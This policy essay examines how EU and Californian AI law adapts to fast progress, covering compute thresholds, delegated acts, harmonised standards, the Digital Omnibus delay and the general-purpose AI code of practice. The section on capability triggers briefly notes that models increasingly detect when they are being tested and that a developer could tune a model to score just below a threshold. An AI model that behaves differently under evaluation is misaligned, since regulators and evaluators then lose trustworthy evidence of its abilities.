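Legislators have mostly used compute thresholds to decide which models a safety law covers. The EU AI Act sets its threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition, and California's law uses 10^26. A badly placed threshold now has real consequences in Europe. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's new enforcement powers let it evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

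### How a compute threshold works

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describe two ways to estimate training computation. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice and the length of the training run. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. The other method starts from the model itself. A common approximation for language models is

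C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the computation, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model trains on. Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates, because a large gap between them may point to a false report.

The main advantage of compute is that developers know the figure early. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the Act's recitals are based on the assumption that developers know in advance when they will cross the threshold, since they have to allocate the chips beforehand. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. A law can therefore cover a new model before anyone has tested it, which no measure of capability allows. Heim and Koessler (2024), in a paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, consider compute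 the most suitable measure available because it correlates with capability and outsiders can check it.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute a very imperfect proxy for risk, less direct than capability, and recommends using it only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. The Act broadly follows this approach, but even a first filter has to pick out the right models.

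### Models that no longer belong above the line

Systemic risk under the EU's Act depends on "high-impact capabilities". *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) cites the Act's definition of these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve. The 10^25 threshold is a fixed proxy for that definition and has not changed since negotiators set it in December 2023.

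Only four models in Epoch AI's database exceeded 10^25 FLOP at the end of that year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites Epoch's later counts of 24 at the end of 2024 and about 30 in April 2025, including two above 10^26, and forecasts the numbers to 2028. The forecast assumes that computing power for AI grows about fourfold a year, that developers use 30 to 40% of it to train models they release, and that it is divided between large and small models as it was in 2017–2023.

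| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 (count) | 4 | 0 |
| 2024 (count) | 24 | 0 |
| 2025 (forecast) | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 (forecast) | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 (forecast) | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 (forecast) | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The forecast rows give the median and, in brackets, the 90% interval. Kumar and Manning checked their method against the real counts for 2020–2023, which all fell inside its intervals. However, they had fitted the method to data from the same years, which makes the check less convincing. The totals also aren't a direct count of models under the Act, because they include some that developers may never offer in Europe and leave out models too obscure for Epoch's database.

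In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice, the experts who chaired the chapter's drafting said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties. They warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. The model counts alone don't prove that the assumption has failed, because thirty models could come from a dozen companies. But they suggest it will fail as more companies can afford a training run that only the leaders could pay for in 2023.

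The main problems with covering too many models are that smaller companies take on duties written for the leading ones, and the regulator spends its time on models whose abilities are no longer unusual. Erben and colleagues recommend concentrating on the 10 to 20 most advanced models and raising the threshold to 10^26.

Raising the threshold tenfold, from 10^25 to 10^26, would delay growth in the number of covered models by only about two years. In Kumar and Manning's median estimates, 24 models are above 10^26 at the end of 2026, 47 a year later and 81 the year after that. From 2026, each year's count is almost the same as the number above 10^25 two years earlier. The number above 10^26 passes 20 before the end of 2026, roughly a year after the study recommended that figure.

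### Capable models below the line

Better training methods, by contrast, let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation. If the amount needed fell by two thirds each year, developers could match a 10^26 FLOP model using less than 10^25 FLOP a little over two years later.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows the size of the effect. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula above gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model performed roughly as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Epoch estimates took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, more than ten times as much.

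Computation used when a model runs is harder to deal with. Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model do more work before it answers. According to the recital quoted in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), the EU counts computation used to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The same operations therefore count towards the threshold when a company runs its model to produce training examples but not when it runs the model for a paying customer, even if hours of extra work let the model solve problems it would otherwise fail.

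Adding this computation to the total would undermine the threshold's main advantage, because the amount varies between users and nobody knows it when training begins. A regulator could estimate the most that a provider will allow per task, but the provider can quickly raise that limit without changing the model.

These gaps probably matter less for the leading companies, whose newest models are likely to be far above 10^25, than for smaller developers and for compact models trained to copy the abilities of large ones.

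Whether to raise or lower the threshold therefore depends on its purpose. To follow the most advanced models, a regulator has to raise it as training runs grow. To cover every model that could, say, help a novice make a biological weapon, the regulator has to lower it as training becomes more efficient, and the number of covered models would then grow even faster. Erben and colleagues leave this choice to policymakers. They add that an ability may become less dangerous as society builds defences, which would be a reason to raise the threshold. The Act's definition points towards following the most advanced models, although a model's dangerous ability does not become harmless just because a newer model is more capable.

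### How the EU can change its threshold

The European Commission can amend the threshold by a delegated act, which changes defined parts of a law without a new legislative procedure. Article 51 of the AI Act requires it to do so "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art, and the Commission judges when that is. According to its 2024 Q&A, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the Commission could change the value or add thresholds.

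Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from each member state, adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. They then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. An objection from either one stops the act. If both say early that they will not object, the act can enter into force sooner. Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power at any time. Otherwise the power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them opposes the extension.

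After the Commission adopts an amendment, the formal wait is normally three to six months. That is fast for legislation, but the Commission appears never to have used its power to amend this threshold. As of 27 July 2026, the threshold in the official text was still 10^25, even though Parliament and the Council had just amended other parts of the Act.

The delay has come before the procedure starts. In January 2025, France asked for an update by that August (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). By July, Germany also wanted a higher threshold, and the Commission planned to brief member states in September (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). Outside experts brought in by the Joint Research Centre worked from September 2024 to June 2025 and produced six studies,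 including the one by Erben and colleagues (Joint Research Centre, 2025). None of the studies represents the Commission's position.

In February 2026, an internal list of the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to a change two months later. Eighteen months passed between the French request and the July 2026 text, at least three times the maximum objection period. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year, but the Commission would still have to act on those reviews for anything to change.

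France and Germany wanted a higher threshold partly to spare their own companies. No similar group of developers would push to lower it to cover efficient models, so the political pressure to raise the threshold is probably stronger than the evidence for raising it.

### Exceptions for single models

The Commission can correct some errors one model at a time, without a delegated act. Under Article 52, it can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It applies criteria listed in an annex, including the number of users and the tools a model can operate; only one criterion concerns compute. The Joint Research Centre also commissioned *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, on how to measure a model's spread, because some harms, such as those from a biased model, grow with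 the number of users.

Designation has no three-month objection period, so it is the quickest way to cover an efficient model like DeepSeek-V3. Someone at the Commission or on the panel still has to notice the model and gather the evidence. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission can also update the criteria by delegated act, but the February 2026 list included systemic-risk criteria among the items to set aside.

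For models above the threshold, the provider can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, explains that Commission guidelines of July 2025 let the provider base this argument on the model's capabilities. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, and the chairs of the safety chapter asked for a "rapid and reliable" mechanism. Exceptions also become a poor substitute for a new threshold as more models cross the current one. With 77 models above it, most of the providers filing arguments would be claiming that their models are exceptions.

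### California's two tests

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets thresholds for both training compute and company revenue. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

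The law has no equivalent of designation or rebuttal, so it excludes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations however capable the model proves to be, and applies to the developer of a mediocre model above the threshold. This makes the rule easy to apply and leaves any correction to the legislature.

Under SB 53, the California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test for coverage is and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favour compute and revenue over capability tests, even if capability is closer to what the law is about.

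The department cannot change the definitions itself. If legislators acted on its first recommendation immediately by passing a bill in the 2027 session, the change would normally apply from January 2028, when the evidence behind it would be at least a year old. The EU can change its threshold faster than California can, but California has a firmer schedule for reviewing its own.

### Thresholds that follow the frontier

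*AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, criticises the EU for relying on a single compute threshold. It says this departs from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not favour one way of building a product over another. One remedy is to keep a compute threshold but set it relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning describe a regulator that looks at the largest existing model every three months and covers new models that used at least a tenth as much computation. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 newly covered models a year through 2028, with no upward trend.

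That would solve the problem of growing numbers without repeated amendments, but it requires reliable figures for the largest training runs, which companies seldom publish. A single extreme run could also exempt everyone else. If one company trained a model ten times larger than any before it, competitors planning a model at the old maximum would be on the edge of exemption, although their models would be no safer. Erben and colleagues suggest using the general trend of frontier training runs to reduce this effect. Neither version helps with efficient models, and developers would find it harder to predict their legal position a year ahead.

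### Thresholds on the developer

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed covering companies rather than models, with a company's annual spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger. Much of what a safety law regulates, such as security against theft or the use of unreleased models inside the company, depends on how the whole company works. This approach also avoids deciding when an updated model becomes a new one, which Erben and colleagues expect to become steadily harder. Once a company is covered, the rules apply whether it uses its chips for training or for generating longer answers.

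Spending and revenue are easier to measure than capability because auditors already check company accounts. But accounts record past activity, so under California's revenue test, a company whose sales take off in January does not become a large frontier developer until the following January. The test would also miss a laboratory that uses investors' money to train a leading model before it has sold anything. A spending test would catch that laboratory but could miss a small team with unusually efficient methods, and companies could dispute which expenses count as AI research. Fixed sums also go out of date, because a $500 million threshold will cover less and less important companies as the industry grows.

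### Capability triggers

A capability trigger is based directly on what the law is concerned with. The high-impact capabilities study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes running many models through a diverse set of benchmarks and applying principal components analysis, a statistical technique that condenses many related scores into a few underlying ones. A regulator could then place each model on the resulting scale and cover those near the top. This test would capture highly capable models that are efficient, and it could account for run-time computation if testers gave each model as much as customers can buy.

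A capability threshold would also have the weaknesses of the tests it relies on. METR's tasks became too easy for the strongest models within months, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. A developer that wants to avoid regulation could train a model to score just below the threshold. General ability may also be a poor predictor of a specific dangerous skill, so a regulator worried about biological weapons would need a separate test for that. Tests also require a finished model, which is too late for rules about how a company protects the model during training. For these reasons, capability works better as a second stage, after regulators have used compute or company size to select the models worth testing.

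### Laws written in advance

In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Penn State law professor Martin Skladany proposes that legislators set rules for future AI developments before they happen. The statutes would use triggers, which take effect when something measurable happens, and sliding scales, which tighten as models improve. For example, a law could ban training data about human psychological weaknesses once models reach a set benchmark, or narrow access to biological models as they become more powerful. Companies already make similar promises voluntarily, but Skladany objects that these don't bind every laboratory, carry no penalties and let private companies decide what is enough.

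A capability trigger resembles the hammer clauses that Congress has used against late agencies, but those clauses take effect on a fixed date, which nobody can dispute. A capability trigger needs an agreed test, a body with authority to declare that a model has passed it, and a rule for what happens if the test stops working. If the trigger names a benchmark that researchers later abandon, the law may never take effect. If the benchmark is easier than its designers thought, costly restrictions may begin for no good reason. Legislators also have to anticipate which event should set off the trigger. Triggers drafted alongside the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would probably have left out general-purpose models, as the proposal did.

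Skladany answers that legislators can amend an adaptive law whenever technology or society changes. But they can amend any statute, and doing so requires the slow procedure that the trigger was meant to avoid.

Even a trigger that works perfectly shortens only part of the delay. It lets a requirement start within days of the event, but its content is as old as the statute. If the trigger came in 2029, safeguards that legislators chose in 2026 would already be three years old when they took effect. The method therefore suits responses that need little technical detail, such as a temporary halt to a release or a duty to let inspectors in.

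## Technical standards written by standards bodies

The EU usually sets "essential requirements" for safety in law, in general terms, and asks a standards body to supply the technical detail. A committee of specialists then works out how a company can meet the requirements. The committee can revise its standard without reopening the law, so in principle the detail can keep changing while the broad duties stay in place. The AI Act uses this method for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Frontier models fall under a different chapter, and nobody has yet begun a harmonised standard for them.

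### How a standard gains legal force

Articles 9 to 15 of the Act contain most of the essential requirements for high-risk systems. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but does not specify what level is appropriate. To fill such gaps, the Commission can request a harmonised standard from the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC. Both are private associations of national standards bodies from 34 countries.

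Once the European Commission has cited the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity. The Commission told the two bodies in its amended request that authorities are to presume the company's system meets the articles the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to show why the system does not meet them.

Companies may prove compliance without using the standard, but Smith, whose newsletter follows the AI Act standards, considers this more complex and costly. He cites the EU cybersecurity rules for radio equipment. Until the Commission recognised the relevant standards in 2025, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive outside assessment, because they could not assess their own products.

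The essential requirement is an open-ended duty, but the standard makes it closer to a fixed requirement for every company that wants the presumption of conformity. Whether the detail stays current then depends on how fast the committee works.

### The stages and how long they take

A European standard typically takes about three years to draft and publish. The first for the AI Act, EN 18286, describes a quality management system, meaning the documented procedures a provider uses to control the design, testing and later modification of its AI systems.

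| Stage | What happens | Usual time | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission asks for standards and sets a deadline | Several months to prepare | May 2023 |
| Drafting | A working group of experts agrees on a text | One to two years, often more | Until October 2025 |
| Public enquiry | National bodies collect comments and vote on the draft | 12 weeks | 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 |
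| Comments | The working group revises the draft | Several months | First half of 2026 |
| Formal vote | National bodies accept or reject the final text | About eight weeks | Approved by 10 July 2026 |
| Citation | The Commission checks the standard and lists it in the Official Journal | Several months | 14 October 2026 |

The citation came 41 months after the request. The enquiry dates come from Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, and the citation date comes from Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules.

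Drafting takes up most of the time. Work on the risk management standard began in April 2024, and the enquiry draft came out in June 2026, according to *AI Risk Management*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Work on the cybersecurity standard began in November 2024. Its draft was due for enquiry in August 2025, but the committee submitted it more than eight months late, on 7 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*.

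CEN and CENELEC normally review a standard within five years of publishing it. They can revise it sooner, but a revision goes through most of the same stages as a new standard, and the Commission then has to cite the new version.

### How the AI Act standards fell behind

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. The Commission sent its request for standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026. Parliament and the member states agreed on the Act's main terms only in December 2023, so the experts spent their first months working towards a law whose text was still changing. They missed both the April deadline and the August deadline that the Commission set when it updated the request in June 2025.

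Smith blames the delay on the number and complexity of the standards, the limited resources of the standards bodies and the effort of reaching consensus in one of the largest European standards committees in memory. He also notes that the Commission asked for standards in areas with no existing state of the art. Other industries have waited even longer. Cement changes far less than AI, yet the revision of Europe's main cement standard has been under way for more than a decade.

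In October 2025 the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted two exceptional measures to speed up standards development, which are described in *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft then passed its public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. They hoped to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

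Several members of the technical committee objected that a smaller drafting group and fewer steps would undermine consensus and could have serious unintended consequences, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a summary of the dispute by the law firm CMS. The drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, on which agreement was proving difficult. CEN and CENELEC replied that the working groups would still see each draft before the enquiry, and that the enquiry would stay open to all national members and stakeholders.

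The critics have a good argument about quality. If the experts learn of a mistake during the enquiry and leave it for the next version, companies can meanwhile gain a presumption of conformity by following a text that its drafters know is flawed. The shortcut also saves fairly little time. EN 18286 took just under six months to go from the end of its enquiry to adoption, so the shortcut could have shortened a process of more than three years by at most that much. Most of the delay comes earlier, as it does with American agency rules.

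Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) confirms that national members approved EN 18286 in a formal vote, so the standard did not use the shortcut. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, 14 months after the original deadline for the whole set.

The rest of the set is unfinished. In July, Danish Standards listed the drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging as out for consultation, and expected consultations on bias and data quality to begin in September. A 12-week enquiry starting in September ends in December, leaving almost no time to meet the target of late 2026, even without a formal vote. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), published in July by Luxembourg's standards authority, also lists standards on transparency, human oversight and conformity assessment as under development. As of 21 October, EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard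 for the Act, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service.

### The Digital Omnibus

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. By autumn 2025, it was clear that most companies would not have standards to follow in time. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act that would postpone those duties. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, presented the delay as time to get the supporting documents ready and denied that the EU was backing down (TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*).

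The Commission originally wanted to tie the duties' start dates to the standards. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), duties for stand-alone high-risk systems would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other tools were available, and duties for AI built into regulated products 12 months after. Both sets of duties would have started by a final date even if the tools were not ready.

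SME United, which represents small businesses, supported the link because its members depend on the standards. But the link would also have given companies, which employ many of the experts who write the standards, a reason to delay them. The Council and Parliament dropped the link and kept only the final dates. This gives everyone certainty, but the duties can no longer start early if the standards are ready early.

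| Duties | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Legislators justified the postponement in the recitals by citing the late standards and member states' delay in setting up national authorities. Industry groups generally welcomed the postponement, although the telecommunications industry wanted a longer one. Consumer and civil society groups opposed it. The Commission estimated that the new timeline would save businesses €68 million to €204 million, but carried out no separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical.

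The EU took just over eight months to change its main AI law, largely to postpone its requirements, compared with 39 months to pass the original Act. Postponement was unusually easy to agree on quickly because it needed no new technical content, most of industry wanted it, and the approaching deadline put pressure on everyone to finish.

The same amendments ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Council proposed the ban in March 2026, and it applies from 2 December 2026, less than nine months later. Providers of systems not built for this purpose must take "reasonable and adequate" measures, which the recitals link to the state of the art. Because this duty is open-ended, legislators did not have to wait for a standard.

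The postponement also affects systems sold after the new dates. A company that puts a type of high-risk system on the market before the duties apply can generally keep selling new units of that type without meeting those duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A 16-month delay therefore lets more systems stay outside the rules for much longer than 16 months.

EN 18286 is an example of how these delays add up. Its public enquiry closed in January 2026, and the duty it supports will apply to the first group of systems in December 2027. By then, any comment from outside the committee will be more than 22 months old.

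### Common specifications

If standards never arrive, Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write the technical detail itself in common specifications, which it adopts by an implementing act after a committee of member-state representatives votes. Providers that follow these specifications get the same presumption of conformity as they would from following standards. A provider that departs from them has to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent, so common specifications put more pressure on companies than a voluntary standard does.

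The Commission can use this power only if it has requested a standard and the request has failed, for instance because the standards bodies refused it or missed the deadline. It must also have no reason to expect a suitable standard within a reasonable time. By late 2025 the bodies had missed two deadlines, but they had also promised results within about a year, which probably made it harder to argue that no standard was coming. The recitals of the Omnibus list common specifications among the tools that were not available in time. The Commission proposed postponing the duties rather than writing the missing detail itself.

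The Commission may also have lacked the staff to do better. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines* reports that it missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. A draft appeared on 19 May. Common specifications would have been harder to write, and many of the people qualified to do so were already working on JTC 21.

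### No standard for frontier models

None of the standards in the current request is for general-purpose models. EN 18286 deals with Article 17 of the Act, which applies to providers of high-risk systems, and the other drafts support neighbouring articles. A hospital supplier whose diagnostic tool is classed as high-risk could use these standards, but OpenAI or Anthropic could not use them to work out how to test a new model for dangerous abilities or protect its weights from theft.

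The Act allows for harmonised standards on general-purpose models too, with the same presumption of conformity. But according to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the Commission had not requested any as of October 2026. The Commission refers developers to the code of practice for general-purpose models, which they can use until standards exist but which does not create a presumption of conformity.

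If the Commission issued a request in January 2027 and the process took as long as it did for EN 18286, the first standard for frontier models would gain legal effect in mid-2030. Over those 41 months, METR's time horizon would grow about 58-fold if it doubled every seven months, and about 1,200-fold if it doubled every four. The Commission could ask for less and set a tighter deadline, but the subject would be more contentious than quality management.

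Because the Commission has not requested a standard for general-purpose models, it also cannot adopt common specifications as a fallback. Article 41 allows them for the duties on these models, but only after a request has failed. The quickest lawful route might be to request a standard with a short deadline, then adopt common specifications if the standards bodies refuse or run late. The committee would then no longer do the drafting, and the process would lose much of the outside expertise that makes standards attractive.

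### Why governments use standards anyway

Standards committees can draw on practical knowledge that few public authorities have. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes a draft cybersecurity standard that covers poisoned training data, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. The draft gives criteria for deciding whether a solution achieves a given security goal. A legislature would struggle to write anything as detailed, and companies are more likely to accept a standard if their own engineers and national standards bodies took part.

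A good standard can also be adopted abroad. Britain is outside the EU, but the British standards body, BSI, published EN 18286 as a British Standard on 23 July 2026 (BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026)). BSI is still a member of CEN and CENELEC, whose members have to adopt European standards as national ones, so this is weaker evidence of foreign demand than a voluntary adoption would be. British companies that sell in the EU still gain a document they can use in both places.

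Consensus makes a standard easier to accept but slower to write. Experts usually take part as volunteers or at their employers' expense, so large companies can afford a place on the committee more easily than charities or small firms. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) complained in a presentation to standards officials that only "professional" standardisers can afford to participate. Trade unions can give a formal opinion on a draft, but ETUC thinks this has little effect, and the national bodies cast the votes.

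Outsiders also find it hard to follow the work. ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that drafts are confidential while the committee is writing them. Even drafts at public enquiry can cost money, and DIN sells the German and English version of the risk management draft from €173.40. One complainant questioned the Commission about the committee's transparency rules and mix of experts before complaining to the European Ombudsman. These are reasons for caution about any further shortcut, because the enquiry is one of the few chances outsiders have to read and influence the text.

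A more basic obstacle is that methods for measuring frontier AI are immature. A standard for steel can specify a strength and a laboratory test for it, but there is no settled test for whether a model would help a novice build a biological weapon, or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. METR's January task set stayed useful for measuring the strongest models for only about as long as one public enquiry lasts.

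Committees can avoid this by standardising a process. The draft on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify what level is acceptable. Such a text could remain usable for years because each company applies it afresh to each system. But it leaves the most important safety decision to the company, and compliance would show only that the company has a procedure for setting limits, not that the limits are strict enough. If a frontier standard took this approach, a regulator would still need some other way to judge the limits.

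### Work at ISO and NIST

The joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission had 44 published standards and 48 under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité. The projects closest to frontier AI include guidance on the risks of generative systems, a series on testing and a common set of data for incident reports. None of the major projects Portail Qualité lists is specifically about frontier models.

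The guidance on generative AI is a technical specification, which ISO uses when a subject is still developing. It needs less agreement than a full standard, so ISO can publish it sooner. European regulators could borrow from it, but Smith warns that the AI Act has requirements that existing international standards do not cover.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to shorten the drafting stage. In a pilot that began in 2025, its staff write a preliminary text, or "zero draft", with informal public input and then hand it to a standards body. The first topics included the documentation and testing of AI systems. Drafting is the stage that has delayed the European standards most, and this approach could let a small expert team do the early writing while keeping a later public enquiry. The standards body still has to reach consensus and vote, and American companies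 are not legally required to follow the resulting standard unless a legislature or agency mandates it.

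## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

Developers of frontier models have no harmonised standard to follow, but they can use the EU's code of practice to work out how to comply with the AI Act. Independent experts led the drafting, which took nine months, compared with 41 months for EN 18286. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, 23 days before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply.

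The code's transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, but its safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, mostly those above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reproduces the safety and security chapter on its web page *Safety & Security Chapter*, along with a statement by the experts who chaired the drafting.

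### What signing changes

Signing the code is voluntary. Its safety chapter sets out one way to meet the extra duties for models with systemic risk in Article 55 of the Act. In its Q&A, the European Commission says that signatories may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, and that it will focus enforcement on whether they follow it. Signing makes supervision easier for a provider, but the code carries no presumption of conformity, so it gives less legal protection than a harmonised standard would.

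A company that doesn't sign the code still has the same legal duties. It must show compliance by "other adequate means", report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient. The Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares the company's measures with those in the code, which makes the code a benchmark even for companies that reject it. Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they work.

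In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta and DeepSeek were not on the list.

The chairs came from industry, academia and policymaking, and revised the text over several rounds of comments from providers, civil society and other experts. They probably worked faster than the standards committees because they needed no vote by national bodies and had a legal deadline only months away. But a voluntary code is of little use if the leading developers refuse to sign it, so those companies had influence over the text. The chairs acknowledge "difficult trade-offs" without saying what they gave up.

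### How the text changes

The AI Office has promised to review the code at least every two years. It can also start an update earlier if the technology or the risks change, or if experience with the Act shows that one is needed. Signatories then receive the new text and an invitation to sign it. They may withdraw from the code at any time.

A new version therefore doesn't automatically bind the companies that signed the old one. If it is much stricter, some signatories may refuse it and try to show compliance in another way. A company that leaves keeps its duties under Article 55 and can expect closer questioning, but the risk of losing signatories still gives the AI Office a reason to keep each revision modest.

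The chairs asked the Commission to announce an updating procedure when it published the code. They wanted regular reviews, for example every two years, that could be less thorough than the original drafting. They also wanted continuous guidance from the AI Office between updates and, in "very rare and exceptional cases", emergency updates that could take effect immediately. The Commission adopted the two-year interval and said the AI Office may issue guidance. It has said only that the office "may propose a streamlined process" for updates, and its Q&A contains no emergency procedure. An emergency procedure would be hard to fit into a voluntary code, since signatories would have to agree in advance to follow a text they had not seen.

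No revision appears to have begun. In September 2026 the Commission's page still offered only the original text. The promise is only to review the code by the end of the two-year period in July 2027, so a new version could come later. If the AI Office started in July 2027 and took nine months, the current text would be 33 months old when its replacement appeared. At the recent pace, METR's time horizon would grow about 300-fold in that time.

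### Duties that renew themselves

The age of the text matters less than it seems from these figures, because most of the safety chapter consists of open-ended duties. Each signatory writes its own safety framework and has to keep revising it.

Measure 1.1 requires the framework to be state-of-the-art and to take into account the models the signatory is developing, selling or using. For each main risk, the signatory defines tiers of increasing danger and describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. Measure 4.1 requires it to define the tiers by measurable model capabilities and to include at least one tier that the model has not reached. A signatory whose model reaches the top tier therefore has to define a higher one.

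In its framework, the company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions. These forecasts could shorten the earliest steps of regulatory lag. If a developer forecasts a model with much more dangerous cyber capabilities within nine months, for example, the AI Office can start preparing before the model exists.

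Measure 1.2 sets out two levels of testing. Throughout a model's life, the signatory runs lighter evaluations, often automated, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies. A trigger could be a date, an amount of training computation, a wider group of users or a new tool for the model. A full assessment, which requires evaluations that are at least state-of-the-art, is due before release and again whenever there is good reason to think the earlier one no longer holds. In this assessment, the signatory identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again.

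Under Measure 3.5, signatories monitor models after release and give independent evaluators free access to the models' most capable versions, including a version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators also see the model's written reasoning where it exists. Signatories can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days.

Measure 1.3 requires the signatory to assess the framework itself every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework has become inadequate or that staff are not following it. The assessment covers the models the signatory expects over the next year and any departures from the framework since the last assessment. Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why. Under Measure 1.4, the signatory must give the AI Office unredacted access to the framework, and to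 any update, within five business days of final approval.

A separate document, the Model Report, explains why a signatory considers a model's risks acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires an update when something materially undermines that explanation, such as a new capability, a serious incident or a better testing method. For its most capable models on the market, the signatory must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this update if the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed, a more capable model will follow within a month, or the model is at least as safe as one already assessed as safe.

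If capabilities double every four months, they grow about 2.8-fold in six months and eightfold in 12. A signatory that reassesses its models at these intervals would see far less growth between assessments than between two versions of the code.

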